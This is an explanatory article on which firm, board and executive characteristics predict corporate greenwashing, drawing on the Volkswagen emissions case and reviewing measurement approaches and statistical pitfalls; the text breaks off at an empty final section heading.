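# Firm, Board and Executive Characteristics That Predict Greenwashing

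## What greenwashing is and why company characteristics might predict it

Greenwashing is the practice of presenting a company's environmental record as better than it is. According to *Mapping the greenwashing research landscape*, a review of 97 papers by Forliano, Battisti and colleagues (2025), the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in the 1980s after staying at a hotel that asked guests to reuse their towels for ecological reasons but had no real environmental strategy. Many researchers now study social claims as well as environmental ones. The wider record that companies report on and rating agencies score is called ESG, short for environmental, social and governance.

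Companies have good reason to exaggerate their environmental record, because consumers and investors reward green credentials and regulators rarely enforce the law against misleading claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, acted on misleading environmental claims only 41 times in the twenty years to 2015, according to Columbia Business School. Yet companies that face the same law and sell in the same markets differ in how much they exaggerate. Investors and regulators would like to predict those differences from facts that are easy to look up, such as a company's size, owners, board and chief executive. Outsiders face the same problem with other company claims that are hard to check, such as AI developers' claims about safety.

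### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, which was about to get stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that contribute to smog and asthma. They could not find a design that met the limits and would still sell, so they wrote software that recognised the government's published test cycle, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software ran the emissions controls in full during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

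Volkswagen told buyers the opposite. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017) lists advertisements claiming that the engines cut nitrogen oxides by 90% and met the strictest federal standards, and that the cars were "green". A commercial during the 2010 Super Bowl showed "Green Police" arresting people for using plastic bags but waving an Audi diesel through a roadblock. On 11 September 2015, Volkswagen (2015) announced that RobecoSAM, the firm that scores companies for the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, had again ranked it the most sustainable carmaker, with 91 points out of 100 and full marks for compliance. One week later, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act, according to the timeline in the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty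 to three felonies.

Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, define greenwashing as the combination of poor environmental performance and positive communication about it. By this definition, a poor performer that keeps quiet is not greenwashing, and neither is a good performer that promotes its record. A company can become a greenwasher by letting its performance decline while it continues to promote it, or by starting to promote it while it remains poor. Delmas and Burbano hold performance fixed and try to explain the communication, because a company can change its message faster than its operations. Statistical studies cannot always separate the two. If a study links weak profits to greenwashing, for example, the weak profits may have worsened the company's environmental performance, increased its positive communication, or both.

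Much greenwashing involves no false statement. Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* treats greenwashing as a form of selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable or harmless facts and leaving out damaging ones. Volkswagen did this in one of its online videos. Two testers put white coffee filters over the tailpipes of a Volkswagen and a "traditional diesel" and compared the stains. The Volkswagen's filter stayed white, but coffee filters catch soot and let gases such as nitrogen oxides through, so the test could not show how much nitrogen oxide the car emitted.

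Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice. The idea comes from research on how organisations win acceptance by adopting the outward forms that society expects while changing little inside. Greenwashing is the kind of decoupling in which a company's environmental claims exceed its conduct. Some companies do the reverse and understate their environmental work, which researchers call greenhushing. A carmaker that gets full marks for compliance while its engines contain test-cheating software is an extreme case of a common pattern. Reuters Events (2015) reported that, across all the companies RobecoSAM assessed in 2015, scores were highest for compliance systems, corporate governance and environmental management systems. Scores were lowest in areas such as operational eco-efficiency, where adopting a policy is not enough and a company has to act.

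Volkswagen's guilty plea established that the company meant to deceive, but intent is usually harder to determine. Scholars disagree about whether greenwashing requires it. Forliano and colleagues cite several who would reserve the word for a clear intention to mislead, while Ghitti, Gianfrate and Palma (2023), in *The agency of greenwashing*, treat any gap between green intentions and green outcomes as a sign of greenwashing, deliberate or not. Delmas and Burbano allow for confusion within a company, as when a marketing department overstates a product's merits because it seldom talks to the people who develop it. The broader definition is the workable one for prediction, since nobody can infer intent from a company's accounts. However, a study that uses it will group companies that lie with those that are too optimistic or badly organised, and what predicts greenwashing in one group may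 not predict it in the others.

The usual data would not have revealed Volkswagen's cheating in time, either. Its annual report for 2014 lists a score of 99 out of 100 for disclosure and an A for performance from the Carbon Disclosure Project, which scores companies' environmental reporting. Anyone who compared the two marks would have concluded that the company's conduct matched what it said. According to *Sustainability ratings*, part of Volkswagen's 2018 annual report, seven rating agencies marked the company down sharply, but only after the cheating became public.

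### Four accounts of why companies differ

Researchers draw on several theories when looking for predictors of greenwashing. The four most relevant to company characteristics each imply whether greenwashing should rise or fall as a characteristic increases.

| Theory | Characteristic | Expected greenwashing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Closer monitoring of managers by directors or large shareholders | Less |
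| Legitimacy | Stronger public pressure to look green | More |
| Signalling | Better real environmental performance | Less |
| Upper echelons | An overconfident chief executive, or pay that rewards a green image | More |

Agency theory starts from the split between shareholders, who own the company, and managers, who run it for them but have their own interests. A green image brings managers praise and less pressure from investors. If the image is exposed as false, the losses come later and fall mostly on shareholders. Managers will therefore exaggerate when nobody monitors them. Marquis and Toffel cite a 1994 study by Abrahamson and Park, which found that companies avoid disclosing bad financial news unless boards and investors actively monitor them. In *Determinants and consequences of corporate social responsibility decoupling*, a review of recent studies, Velte (2023) concludes that decoupling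 is greater where corporate governance is weak.

The argument assumes that greenwashing hurts shareholders. Ghitti and colleagues find that companies that greenwash more have lower market values, but they also cite earlier work that found no significant market penalty. If greenwashing is profitable, a vigilant board that serves shareholders has little reason to stop it.

According to legitimacy theory, a company needs society's acceptance to operate. When that acceptance is in doubt, the company can change what it does or how it looks. Changing how it looks costs less, so companies under pressure use symbolic gestures to gain acceptance. Greenwashing should therefore be most common among the companies that face the most pressure: big listed companies, consumer brands and firms in polluting industries.

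The attention that creates the pressure also makes exaggeration riskier. Marquis and Toffel studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007 and found that the more environmentally damaging ones were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny. So high visibility encourages greenwashing when a company's audience sees only its advertising, but deters it when the audience can check its emissions.

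Signalling theory assumes that a company knows its own record and outsiders do not. Good performers want to close this gap, so they disclose more, including detailed figures that poor performers would be embarrassed to match. Poor performers publish only what flatters them, so greenwashing should be concentrated among them. Volkswagen's 2014 annual report describes top ratings as sending "a clear signal" to stakeholders. But a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones cannot easily copy it, and Volkswagen used software to copy it for about seven years.

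The worst polluters should hide the most if signalling is the stronger force, and the least if scrutiny is. Marquis and Toffel set out both predictions before turning to their data, which favoured scrutiny. This is one result, from a period when environmental reporting was still spreading, but it is a reason not to assume that the dirtiest company has the most misleading report.

According to upper echelons theory, a company's choices reflect the experience, values and personality of its top executives. Researchers usually consider executives' incentives as well. Delmas and Burbano do not name the theory, but they describe how it could work. One mechanism is optimistic bias. They cite a survey in which 80% of new entrepreneurs put their own chances of success at 70% or better and a third put them at 100%, while the average chance they gave a similar business was 59%. A chief executive with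 the same bias may announce a climate target in good faith and miss it by a wide margin. Another mechanism is impatience, where an executive makes a promise now, plans to pay for it later, and postpones the spending again when the time comes.

Incentives can have the same effect. Burbano told Columbia Business School that managers whose rewards depend on how much they communicate about the environment may do so only to meet the requirement. Pay that depends on verified results should have the opposite effect. Because the direction it predicts depends on which trait or pay plan a researcher picks, upper echelons theory is the most flexible of the four theories, which makes it hard to refute.

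Of the 97 papers Forliano and colleagues reviewed, 15 used signalling theory, 12 used legitimacy theory and only 4 used agency theory. Their count does not include upper echelons theory, which they mention only as a suggestion for future work. The literature they reviewed is therefore more useful for understanding how companies communicate with the public than for understanding the people who run them.

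### One characteristic, two signs

An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no material business or family tie to it. Agency theory predicts that companies with more independent directors will greenwash less, because these directors do not owe their careers to the chief executive and so can question claims that look too good.

Ghitti and colleagues predicted and found the reverse. One of their reasons is that independent directors have their own reputations to protect. A company's green credentials make its directors look good to stakeholders and may help them win further board seats. This applies legitimacy theory to individuals, because directors in the public eye gain approval from symbols whether or not there is much substance behind them. Ghitti and colleagues also draw on work suggesting that insiders make better use of private information about the business.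 An outsider who visits a few times a year may not know enough to recognise an empty claim.

Both arguments are reasonable, so a study can explain either a positive or a negative association, and having an explanation adds little to the credibility of the result. The details are more informative than the sign. If monitoring matters, independent directors should reduce greenwashing most where they have the time and expertise to check claims. If reputation matters, they should increase it most where they are hoping for other appointments. Without such details, the credibility of the result depends on the statistics.

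### Reading the statistics

In this invented example, a researcher has a greenwashing score for each of 1,000 companies and knows what percentage of each board is independent. The *standard deviation* measures how spread out the companies are, and is roughly their typical distance from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of companies score between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of board independence is 15 percentage points.

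A regression finds the straight line that best fits the data:

score = a + b × independence + error

Here b is the *regression coefficient*, the average difference in score between companies whose board independence differs by one percentage point. If b is −0.01, a company with 15 points more independence than another scores 0.15 standard deviations lower on average, enough to move a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 44th percentile. This difference is real but too small to be a basis for judging a single company.

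A different sample of 1,000 companies would have given a slightly different b. The *standard error* measures how much b would typically vary between such samples. With a standard error of 0.004, the plausible range runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.018 to −0.002. Zero lies outside that range, so the result is *statistically significant* at the conventional 5% level. This means that if independence and greenwashing were unrelated, chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero less than 5% of the time.

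Statistical significance doesn't measure how important a finding is or how likely it is to be true. Standard errors shrink as samples grow: four times as many companies halves the standard error. In a big enough sample, even a trivial coefficient becomes significant, so its size always has to be judged separately.

Large companies tend to have more independent boards, and they also face more public pressure. A regression that ignores size will credit the board with some of what size does. The remedy is a *control variable*, an extra term in the equation:

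score = a + b × independence + c × size + error

Now b is a comparison between companies of the same size. Researchers can control only for things they have thought of and can measure, which leaves out a good deal, such as a company's culture.

*Fixed effects* deal with some of the rest. If the data cover several years, the researcher can give each company its own baseline in place of the common a. The regression then compares each company with itself, testing whether its score was lower in years when its board was more independent. Anything about the company that stays constant drops out, whether or not it was measured. Year fixed effects do the same for events that hit every company at once, such as a new reporting law, and industry fixed effects confine the comparison to companies in the same industry.

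Company fixed effects remove everything about a company that stays constant, so researchers can't use them to estimate the influence of a characteristic that never changes, such as having been founded by the state. They can estimate the influence of a characteristic that changes slowly, as most board and ownership characteristics do, but with a larger standard error. If a predictor loses its significance once a researcher adds company fixed effects, the original relationship may therefore have been spurious, or the data may contain too few changes to tell.

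## Measuring the gap between what a company says and what it does

A regression on greenwashing requires a greenwashing score for every company in the sample. No official score exists, so researchers build their own from data that cover hundreds or thousands of companies, mainly ESG ratings, company reports, and records of accidents and penalties. They disagree about what should count as talk and what as conduct, and the same company can look like a greenwasher on one measure and honest on another.

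In *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger (2025) looked for every study up to February 2024 that had measured greenwashing at company level from existing data, and found 111. Of these, 52 cover Chinese companies and 20 cover American ones. Some studies used more than one measure, so the counts below add up to 120.

| Approach | What researchers compare | Uses |
|---|---|---|
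| Peer-relative greenwashing score | Amount of ESG information published, against an ESG rating | 30 |
| Content analysis | Wording of company reports, against a record of conduct | 27 |
| Selected ESG data points or ratings | Symbolic actions, against substantive ones | 14 |
| Selective disclosure magnitude | Share of indicators reported, against the share of damage they cover | 11 |
| Omission and vagueness | Topics reported, and reported with facts, against topics expected | 10 |
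| All others | Various, including accusations and rating disagreements | 28 |

The reviewers call 111 of the 120 measures hypothetical because these measures pick out companies that seem likely to be greenwashing without identifying a particular misleading claim. The other nine are incident-based and count a company as greenwashing only when its claims coincide with a documented violation, accident or accusation.

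### Disclosure minus performance

*Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures* (Yu, Luu and Chen, 2020) introduced the most popular measure, the peer-relative greenwashing score. Its sample was 1,925 large companies in 47 countries and territories between 2012 and 2016, excluding financial firms, whose disclosure depends on banking rules, and firms based in tax havens.

To measure what companies said, the study used Bloomberg's disclosure score, which runs from 0.1 to 100 and rates how much environmental, social and governance (ESG) information a company publishes, good or bad. To measure what they did, it used the performance score from Asset4, a rating system then owned by Thomson Reuters, which runs from 0 to 100. The Asset4 score was first re-weighted so that each of the three ESG areas had the same weight as in Bloomberg's score.

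The average company scored 33 for disclosure and 58 for performance, so subtracting one raw score from the other would make almost everyone look modest. Yu and colleagues therefore standardised both scores, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average:

score = (disclosure − 33) / SD of disclosure − (performance − 58) / SD of performance

The averages are real, but suppose for illustration that the standard deviations are 12 for disclosure and 20 for performance. A company with 45 for disclosure and 48 for performance is 1 standard deviation above average on disclosure and 0.5 below average on performance, so its score is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. A positive score means the company ranks higher for disclosure than for performance, and a negative score means the reverse.

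The last step is to subtract the average score of the company's sector. Materials companies had the highest average, 0.15, and telecommunications companies the lowest, −0.13. If the company in the example makes cement, its final score is 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35. Yu and colleagues then regressed these adjusted scores on characteristics such as board independence, institutional ownership and the level of corruption in the company's home country.

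Much of the measure's appeal is that it is cheap to compute from databases most business schools already pay for. But it does not match the usual definition of greenwashing very well. Delmas and Burbano's definition requires positive communication, whereas Bloomberg's score rises with any communication. A company that publishes full figures on its spills, injuries and fines will get a high disclosure score and probably a low performance score, so it will look like a greenwasher because it was candid.

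The score also combines environmental, social and governance matters. Lublóy and colleagues consider this a mistake, partly because the three can conflict. For example, a new coal plant pollutes the air but may supply cheap and reliable power. In Yu and colleagues' data, companies in Japan and South Korea disclosed a lot but had low performance scores, especially for governance, where the Japanese average was 11 out of 100, compared with 51 for the whole sample. A Japanese company could therefore get a high greenwashing score because of how its board works, even if everything it said about the environment was accurate.

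Lublóy and colleagues' main technical objection is that the score does not really compare companies with their peers. Yu and colleagues standardised across the whole sample, which mixes miners with software firms. Subtracting the sector average afterwards corrects for sectors that disclose more or perform worse on average, but not for how much companies within a sector differ from one another. In the illustrative figures, the whole-sample standard deviation is 12, so a company that discloses 8 points more than its sector's average gets 8/12 = 0.67 for the difference in any sector. In a sector with a standard deviation of only 4, those 8 points are 2 standard deviations, which is much more unusual. The reviewers would standardise both scores within each industry, but only two of the 30 studies did so. Only six mention re-weighting the performance score, so in most of the others the disclosure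 and performance scores probably weight the same topics differently.

### Whether ESG ratings measure conduct

A peer-relative score is only as reliable as the performance rating it uses, and rating agencies often disagree about the same company. Lublóy and colleagues, citing work by Berg and others, say this is because agencies cover different topics, use different indicators for the same topic, and weight the topics differently. The first two differences cause most of the disagreement. In the example above, one agency placed the company half a standard deviation below average. If another agency placed the same company one standard deviation above average, its greenwashing score before the sector adjustment would drop from 1.5 to 0.

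Two studies can use the same formula and still measure different things if their performance ratings come from different agencies. Of the 30 studies, 17 took their ratings from Asset4 or its successors, nine from Huazheng and four from Wind. Lublóy and colleagues recommend repeating each analysis with ratings from several agencies. Ghitti and colleagues treated disagreement between agencies as a sign of greenwashing in itself, but Lublóy and colleagues think this may be misleading because agencies can disagree about an honest company.

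Using several agencies helps only if they make different mistakes. In *What you see is not what you get*, Kathan, Utz and colleagues (2025) found signs that the agencies make the same mistake. The researchers studied 848 companies from the STOXX Europe 600 share index between 2015 and 2023. Research assistants searched the web, campaigners' sites and social media for accusations of greenwashing, and 417 cases passed their quality checks. Four other researchers rated the severity of each case from 0% to 100%.

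Researchers used a regression to identify which company characteristics were associated with more severe cases of greenwashing, and combined these into two indices. The index of apparent environmental performance includes emissions targets, environmental partnerships, and policies on water and energy efficiency. The index of real performance includes greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue and the number of reported incidents, such as damage to ecosystems. Between 2015 and 2023, average apparent performance rose by about 40%, while average real performance hardly changed.

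They then correlated each index with the scores that investors and researchers use. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two quantities have no straight-line relationship.

| Score | Correlation with apparent performance | Correlation with real performance |
|---|---|---|
| LSEG ESG score (successor to Asset4) | 0.57 | −0.26 |
| Bloomberg ESG score | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| Bloomberg disclosure score | 0.55 | −0.22 |

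Companies with high ESG scores had more targets and policies, but somewhat worse environmental records. All six components of apparent performance come from LSEG's own data, which inflates the 0.57 correlation with LSEG's scores, so Bloomberg's 0.38 is a fairer guide. The incident counts used to measure real performance aren't adjusted for company size. Large companies have more operations that can go wrong and more journalists watching them, and they also tend to have higher ESG scores, so size could explain some of the negative correlation. Still, a high ESG score seems to be poor evidence of good environmental conduct.

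If so, the peer-relative score does not measure the gap between talk and action, because it subtracts one measure of talk from another. The disclosure score and the LSEG rating have nearly the same correlations with the two indices. Yu and colleagues' figures also suggest that the two scores they subtract overlap. When two standardised scores have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference between them (its standard deviation squared) is 2 − 2r. The standard deviation of their greenwashing score, before the sector adjustment, was 0.79, so r must have been about 0.69. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what they have in common, and much of what is left may be differences in how Bloomberg and Asset4 collect their data.

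Kathan and colleagues tested this by calculating the same type of score for their European companies, dividing the company-years into four equal groups by score, and counting the greenwashing cases in each. The group with the highest scores contained 98 of the 391 cases for which they had data, as would be expected by chance. When they replaced LSEG's performance rating with Bloomberg's, that group contained 119 of 376 cases, or 32%. Standardising within each industry and year, which is close to the correction that Lublóy and colleagues propose, gave similar results. Bloomberg's disclosure score alone did much better. The quarter of company-years with the most disclosure contained 210 of 390 cases.

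Accusations are an imperfect benchmark. Campaigners and journalists target well-known companies, which also disclose the most, and the 417 cases cannot include greenwashing that nobody has noticed. A measure designed to find hidden greenwashing might therefore differ from a list of public accusations without being wrong. But it should still match the list more often than by chance, unless the accusations are mostly unfounded.

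Kathan and colleagues' model, which compares apparent with real performance, did better. At the best cut-off, it flagged 75% of the company-years with a case and 18% of those without. Since only 7% of company-years had a case, about three-quarters of the flagged company-years had none. The team also tested the model on the same data they had used to fit it, which makes any model look more accurate than it would on new data.

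### What company reports leave out

Another approach avoids ratings of conduct altogether and looks for gaps in what a company publishes. Marquis and Toffel measure selective disclosure by comparing how many environmental indicators a company reports with how much of its damage those indicators cover:

selective disclosure = indicators reported / relevant indicators − damage covered by reported indicators / total damage

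A company's score is the share of relevant indicators it reports minus the share of its environmental damage that those indicators account for. A company that reports eight of ten relevant indicators looks transparent, but if those eight account for only 30% of its damage, its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway company that reports 22 of 27 pollutants but leaves out five that cause 49% of its damage, which gives a score of 0.3. The maximum is close to 1. The score is negative when a company reports only a few indicators but they account for most of its damage, as when a cement maker publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions.

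The damage figures come from Trucost, a firm that models companies' environmental costs. Trucost divides a company's revenue among 464 industries, estimates the pollution and resource use associated with that revenue, and multiplies each quantity by an estimate of its cost to society, such as $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas. Expressing damage in dollars makes it possible to compare pollutants as different as arsenic and methane, but the score then depends on a proprietary model that outsiders cannot check in detail.

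A company that reports either nothing or everything scores 0. Marquis and Toffel argue that neither creates a misleading impression, and their results barely changed when they excluded companies that reported nothing. The formula also limits how high a company that reports little can score. A company that reports two harmless indicators out of ten cannot score above 0.2, whereas one that reports eight can reach almost 0.8. A finding that some type of company discloses more selectively may therefore partly reflect how much those companies publish.

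Lublóy and colleagues' most serious objection is that the measure does not reflect what happens to the environment. Suppose a company causes $100 million of damage and its reported indicators cover $30 million of it. If the company halves every kind of pollution, those figures fall to $50 million and $15 million, but the covered share stays at 30% and the score stays at 0.5. The measure also relies on published figures being accurate, so a company that understates its emissions gets the same credit as one that reports them correctly. The reviewers still consider it a valuable and reliable measure of selective disclosure, provided it is not treated as a measure of conduct.

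Huang and Huang (2020) developed a measure for Chinese companies that also takes account of vague language. As Lublóy and colleagues describe it, researchers read a company's reports and check them against 20 topics that Chinese rules and guidelines expect it to cover, such as water use, waste and pollution accidents. They mark each topic as missing, symbolic (general statements that are hard to verify and easy to imitate) or substantive (facts, cases or figures). Then they calculate:

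omission = (1 − topics disclosed / topics expected) × 100

vagueness = (topics disclosed symbolically / topics disclosed) × 100

greenwashing = √(omission × vagueness)

A company that covers 12 of the 20 topics, nine of them symbolically, has an omission score of 40 and a vagueness score of 75. The geometric mean of the two scores is the square root of 40 × 75, or about 55. It is high only when both scores are high.

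The measure also produces strange results at the extremes. A company that covers all 20 topics in empty phrases gets a greenwashing score of 0 because its omission score is 0. A company that gives solid figures on one topic and ignores the other 19 also gets a greenwashing score of 0, because its vagueness score is 0. It therefore helps to look at omission and vagueness separately as well as together.

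Lublóy and colleagues add that the measure gives every topic equal weight in every industry, although a software firm may be vague about exhaust emissions because it has few. Scoring depends on the reader's judgement, and others cannot check the scores because the studies did not publish their data. All ten studies that used this approach were about China, where researchers can download the reports from a single database. Reading the reports was slow when the reviewers finished their search in early 2024. Language models can now do much of the reading, but researchers still have to check the results.

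### Claims that coincide with documented harm

Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy (2024), in *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement*, put documented events on the conduct side of the comparison. These are the same three researchers who wrote the review, which recommends incident-based measures, so their enthusiasm for the approach is not entirely disinterested. Their indicator has only two values:

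greenwashing = 1 if the environmental score rose and the company caused an environmental loss that year; otherwise 0

The environmental score is the environmental part of the ESG rating from Refinitiv, now part of LSEG. The losses come from a commercial database of publicly reported operational losses above $100,000. They include losses from spills, fires, explosions and failed products. The researchers kept a loss only if a court or regulator had held the company responsible or the company had admitted responsibility. These made up 37% of the database's damage events. If the misconduct had lasted several years, the researchers spread the loss evenly across those years.

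Suppose a court orders a company to pay $6 million for a leak that lasted from 2012 to 2014, or $2 million for each year. The company's environmental score was 70 in 2011, 72 in 2012, 71 in 2013 and 75 in 2014. The indicator is 1 in 2012 and 2014. It is 0 in 2013 because the score fell that year, even though the leak continued.

The sample covered 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed countries from 2008 to 2020. About 7% of them met both conditions in at least one year, and in the energy sector more than 40% did. Keresztúri and colleagues regard 7% as a lower bound for this kind of greenwashing because their indicator leaves out routine emissions, incidents that companies concealed, and cases where a company escaped legal responsibility.

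This measure captures conduct much more reliably than an ESG rating does, but it captures talk poorly. A rating can rise without the company making any new claim, and the indicator reflects only whether the rating rose, not how high it is. In the year of a spill, a company whose rating rises from 20 to 21 counts as greenwashing, while one whose rating falls from 95 to 94 does not. If ratings rise in about half of all years for unrelated reasons, the indicator picks out a nearly random half of the years with serious incidents, so anything that prevents spills will appear to prevent greenwashing.

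Keresztúri and colleagues partly guard against this by running the same regression on two other groups: companies whose scores rose in a year without a loss, and companies whose scores rose in a year with a loss beyond their control. A more direct check would be to look only at years in which a company was responsible for a loss, and compare those in which its score rose with those in which it fell.

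The two most prominent designs also contradict each other. Yu and colleagues treat ratings from Asset4 as a measure of conduct, while Keresztúri and colleagues treat ratings from its successor as a measure of talk. Kathan and colleagues' correlations favour treating the ratings as a measure of talk, at least for recent European data.

Other researchers start from accusations. RepRisk, a data provider, screens more than 100,000 public sources in 23 languages, excluding what companies publish about themselves, and records greenwashing when misleading communication coincides with an environmental problem. One team found 15,039 cases of misleading communication between 2010 and 2021 in RepRisk's data, of which 9,952 concerned the environment. The count depends heavily on who classifies the cases. The European Union's securities regulator found 257 cases by searching RepRisk's descriptions for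 the word "greenwashing", but 630 when two of its experts read the descriptions.

Incident-based measures only count incidents that somebody has discovered, which is an important limitation for prediction. In the example of the leak, a researcher working in 2020 can assign the loss to 2012, but an investor in 2012 could not have known about it. Companies in countries with an active press and strict regulators will also have more recorded incidents than equally bad companies elsewhere. A characteristic that makes a company easier to catch can therefore appear to make it more likely to greenwash.

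### Choosing a measure

Marquis and Toffel's measure is the best of the four for studying whether companies hide their worst pollutants behind a long list of minor ones. It is unsuitable for judging whether a company has become cleaner or whether its figures are true. Huang and Huang's measure is more useful for studying vague language, particularly in China, where reports are readily available and there is an agreed list of topics.

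Keresztúri and colleagues' indicator is the most suitable for identifying companies that do serious harm while their image improves, because a court, a regulator or the company itself has established the facts. It works better for comparing groups of companies than for judging a single one. Serious incidents are rare, so a value of 0 is weak evidence that a company is honest.

The peer-relative score is the easiest measure to apply to a large international sample, and 30 studies have used it. Much of the evidence on company characteristics therefore depends on it, but it is best treated as a rough screen. A finding is more credible if it holds when researchers standardise scores within industries, when they use ratings from more than one agency, and when the score covers only environmental matters. It is even more credible if it holds when they replace the performance rating with measured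 emissions or recorded violations.

Restricting the performance score to environmental matters is particularly important in studies of boards. If the score also covers governance, a company may score higher for having independent directors. This lowers its greenwashing score, even if the directors never look at an environmental claim. Researchers testing whether independent directors reduce greenwashing should therefore use a performance measure that excludes board independence.

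## Testing whether a reported predictor is real and how much it forecasts

The first thing to check about a reported link between a company characteristic and greenwashing is whether the characteristic is already part of the greenwashing score. If it is, the study has tested very little and further checks hardly matter. If it is not, the next checks are whether the characteristic causes greenwashing, whether the result would hold up in other studies and countries, and how much it helps in judging a single company.

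### Overlap between the predictor and the score

Yu and colleagues found that companies with more independent directors had lower greenwashing scores. The correlation of −0.38 was the strongest for any characteristic they studied. But the score includes a performance rating based partly on governance (board functions, shareholder rights and pay policy), so appointing independent directors may be enough to lower the score.

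A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In their regressions, a board of only independent directors goes with a greenwashing score about 0.86 lower than a board with none. If the standard deviation of the performance score is 20 points, as in the earlier example, and governance makes up a third of that score, a difference of 0.86 requires about 17 more points for performance, or about 52 more for governance. Differences almost that large occur in the data. Japanese companies, which make up 282 of the 1,925, average 40 points below the whole sample on governance, and the regression does not give each country its own baseline.

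The true overlap may be smaller, because Bloomberg's disclosure score also has a governance part and independent boards may publish more about themselves. Still, the overlap could account for much of the result.

Company size can also enter a score less obviously, through the denominator. Lublóy and colleagues describe measures, such as one by Gull and colleagues, that divide the gap between disclosure and performance by the logarithm of the company's assets. Suppose two companies have the same gap of 30 points, but one has assets of $1 billion and the other $100 billion. The larger company's score is 18% lower if the researcher records assets in dollars, and 40% lower if the researcher records them in millions of dollars. A regression of this score on size would make large companies appear to greenwash less, even if size made no difference to the gap.

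Eckberg's (2025) University of Regensburg dissertation, *Sustainability performance and corporate greenwashing*, uses public accusations of greenwashing as its outcome. Its regressions leave out records of other environmental misconduct because these partly measure the same thing as the accusations.

### Reverse causation and omitted causes

A company accused of greenwashing might appoint independent directors to repair its reputation, and a regression on a single year's data could not show whether the appointments were a cause or a result of the greenwashing. Researchers often use last year's characteristics to explain this year's greenwashing for this reason. Eckberg did this and the results hardly changed. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company's size or ownership is usually almost the same from one year to the next.

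Omitted causes are harder to rule out. When Eckberg left company size out of the regressions, companies followed by more financial analysts seemed much more likely to face accusations. With size included, the link disappeared. In Yu and colleagues' data, controls also weakened the link between greenwashing and cross-listing, which means having shares listed on a foreign exchange as well as at home. Cross-listed companies' greenwashing scores were 0.29 lower without controls, 0.17 lower with controls for other company characteristics, and 0.14 lower when country characteristics were added. The measured characteristics therefore accounted for about half of the original difference, and unmeasured ones may account for some of the rest. Neither study used company fixed effects.

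Better evidence comes from events that change a characteristic for reasons unrelated to greenwashing. Suppose a country requires company boards to be 40% female. Companies well below the quota have to recruit women, while companies already above it can carry on as before. Researchers can then compare how the two groups change:

effect = change in companies that had to recruit − change in companies that did not

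If the average greenwashing score falls by 0.3 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the quota's estimated effect is −0.2. The second group's fall is used to estimate how much the first group's score would have fallen anyway, for example because of a new reporting law. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups' scores would have changed equally without the quota. Nobody can verify that directly, but it is more believable if the scores changed by similar amounts in the years before the quota.

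Studies of gender quotas can establish the direction of cause, since greenwashing did not prompt the appointments. But the new directors may also differ from existing ones in age, professional background and time on the board, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of the directors' sex. Studies of board reforms have a similar limitation. A single law often changes the number of independent directors, the committees they sit on and the rules for auditors all at once, so a study can show that the reform worked but not which change was responsible.

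The sudden death of a chief executive can help test whether that person influenced the company's environmental claims. A correlation between the two doesn't show this, because a boastful company may choose a boastful chief executive. But the timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash has nothing to do with the claims, so if they change afterwards by more than they do at similar companies, the chief executive probably influenced them. However, such deaths are rare and disrupt the company in other ways, and the successor will differ from the predecessor in many traits at once.

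Studies of this kind can still disagree. *The Determinants of ESG Decoupling*, by Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and April 2025, including two with opposite findings on green finance reform. Hu and colleagues found that the reform increased greenwashing by easing companies' access to money and making executives more short-sighted, while Tong and colleagues found that pilot zones for the reform reduced greenwashing through closer monitoring. Studying a reform that companies did not choose removes one source of error, but the result still depends on the measure, the period and the comparison group.

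### Unpublished results and narrow samples

Journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, which is called *publication bias*. If 20 teams test a characteristic that has nothing to do with greenwashing, on average one of them will find a link that is significant at the 5% level. If only that team publishes, readers will see one study in favour and none against. A single team can also report a false link if it tries several measures of greenwashing and reports only the one that gives a significant result. With five unrelated measures, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

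Publication bias also exaggerates real effects. In the invented example of board independence, the standard error was 0.004, so a coefficient had to be at least about 0.008 from zero to be significant. If the true coefficient were −0.004, every significant negative estimate would be at least about twice the true size. Small studies have larger standard errors, so their significant estimates exaggerate more, and a literature in which the smallest samples produce the largest effects is suspicious.

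Readers can't see results that researchers left unpublished, but they can check whether a study reports any that failed to support its predictions. Yu and colleagues reported two. They expected larger boards to reduce greenwashing but found no significant effect, and they expected more greenwashing in countries with fewer political rights but found less. Literature reviews tend to omit results like these. Cai and colleagues' summary table has columns for factors that increase or reduce decoupling, but none for factors that make no difference. The table includes Yu and colleagues' finding on independent directors but omits their finding on board size.

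Much of the evidence also comes from China. Almost half of the studies that Lublóy and colleagues reviewed cover Chinese companies, and in Cai and colleagues' more recent review the share is 78%. A finding about state ownership, or about directors whose appointment depends on a state owner, may not apply to American companies. It may not even apply throughout China, since Cai and colleagues report that new environmental protection laws curbed greenwashing more in developed regions and among private companies. If ten Chinese studies use the same ratings for many of the same companies, they will also share the same errors, which makes them weaker evidence than ten independent studies.

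Yu and colleagues' sample is international but contains only large companies, and Eckberg's comes from a European share index. Anyone judging a small or private company has to extrapolate from both.

### How much a predictor explains

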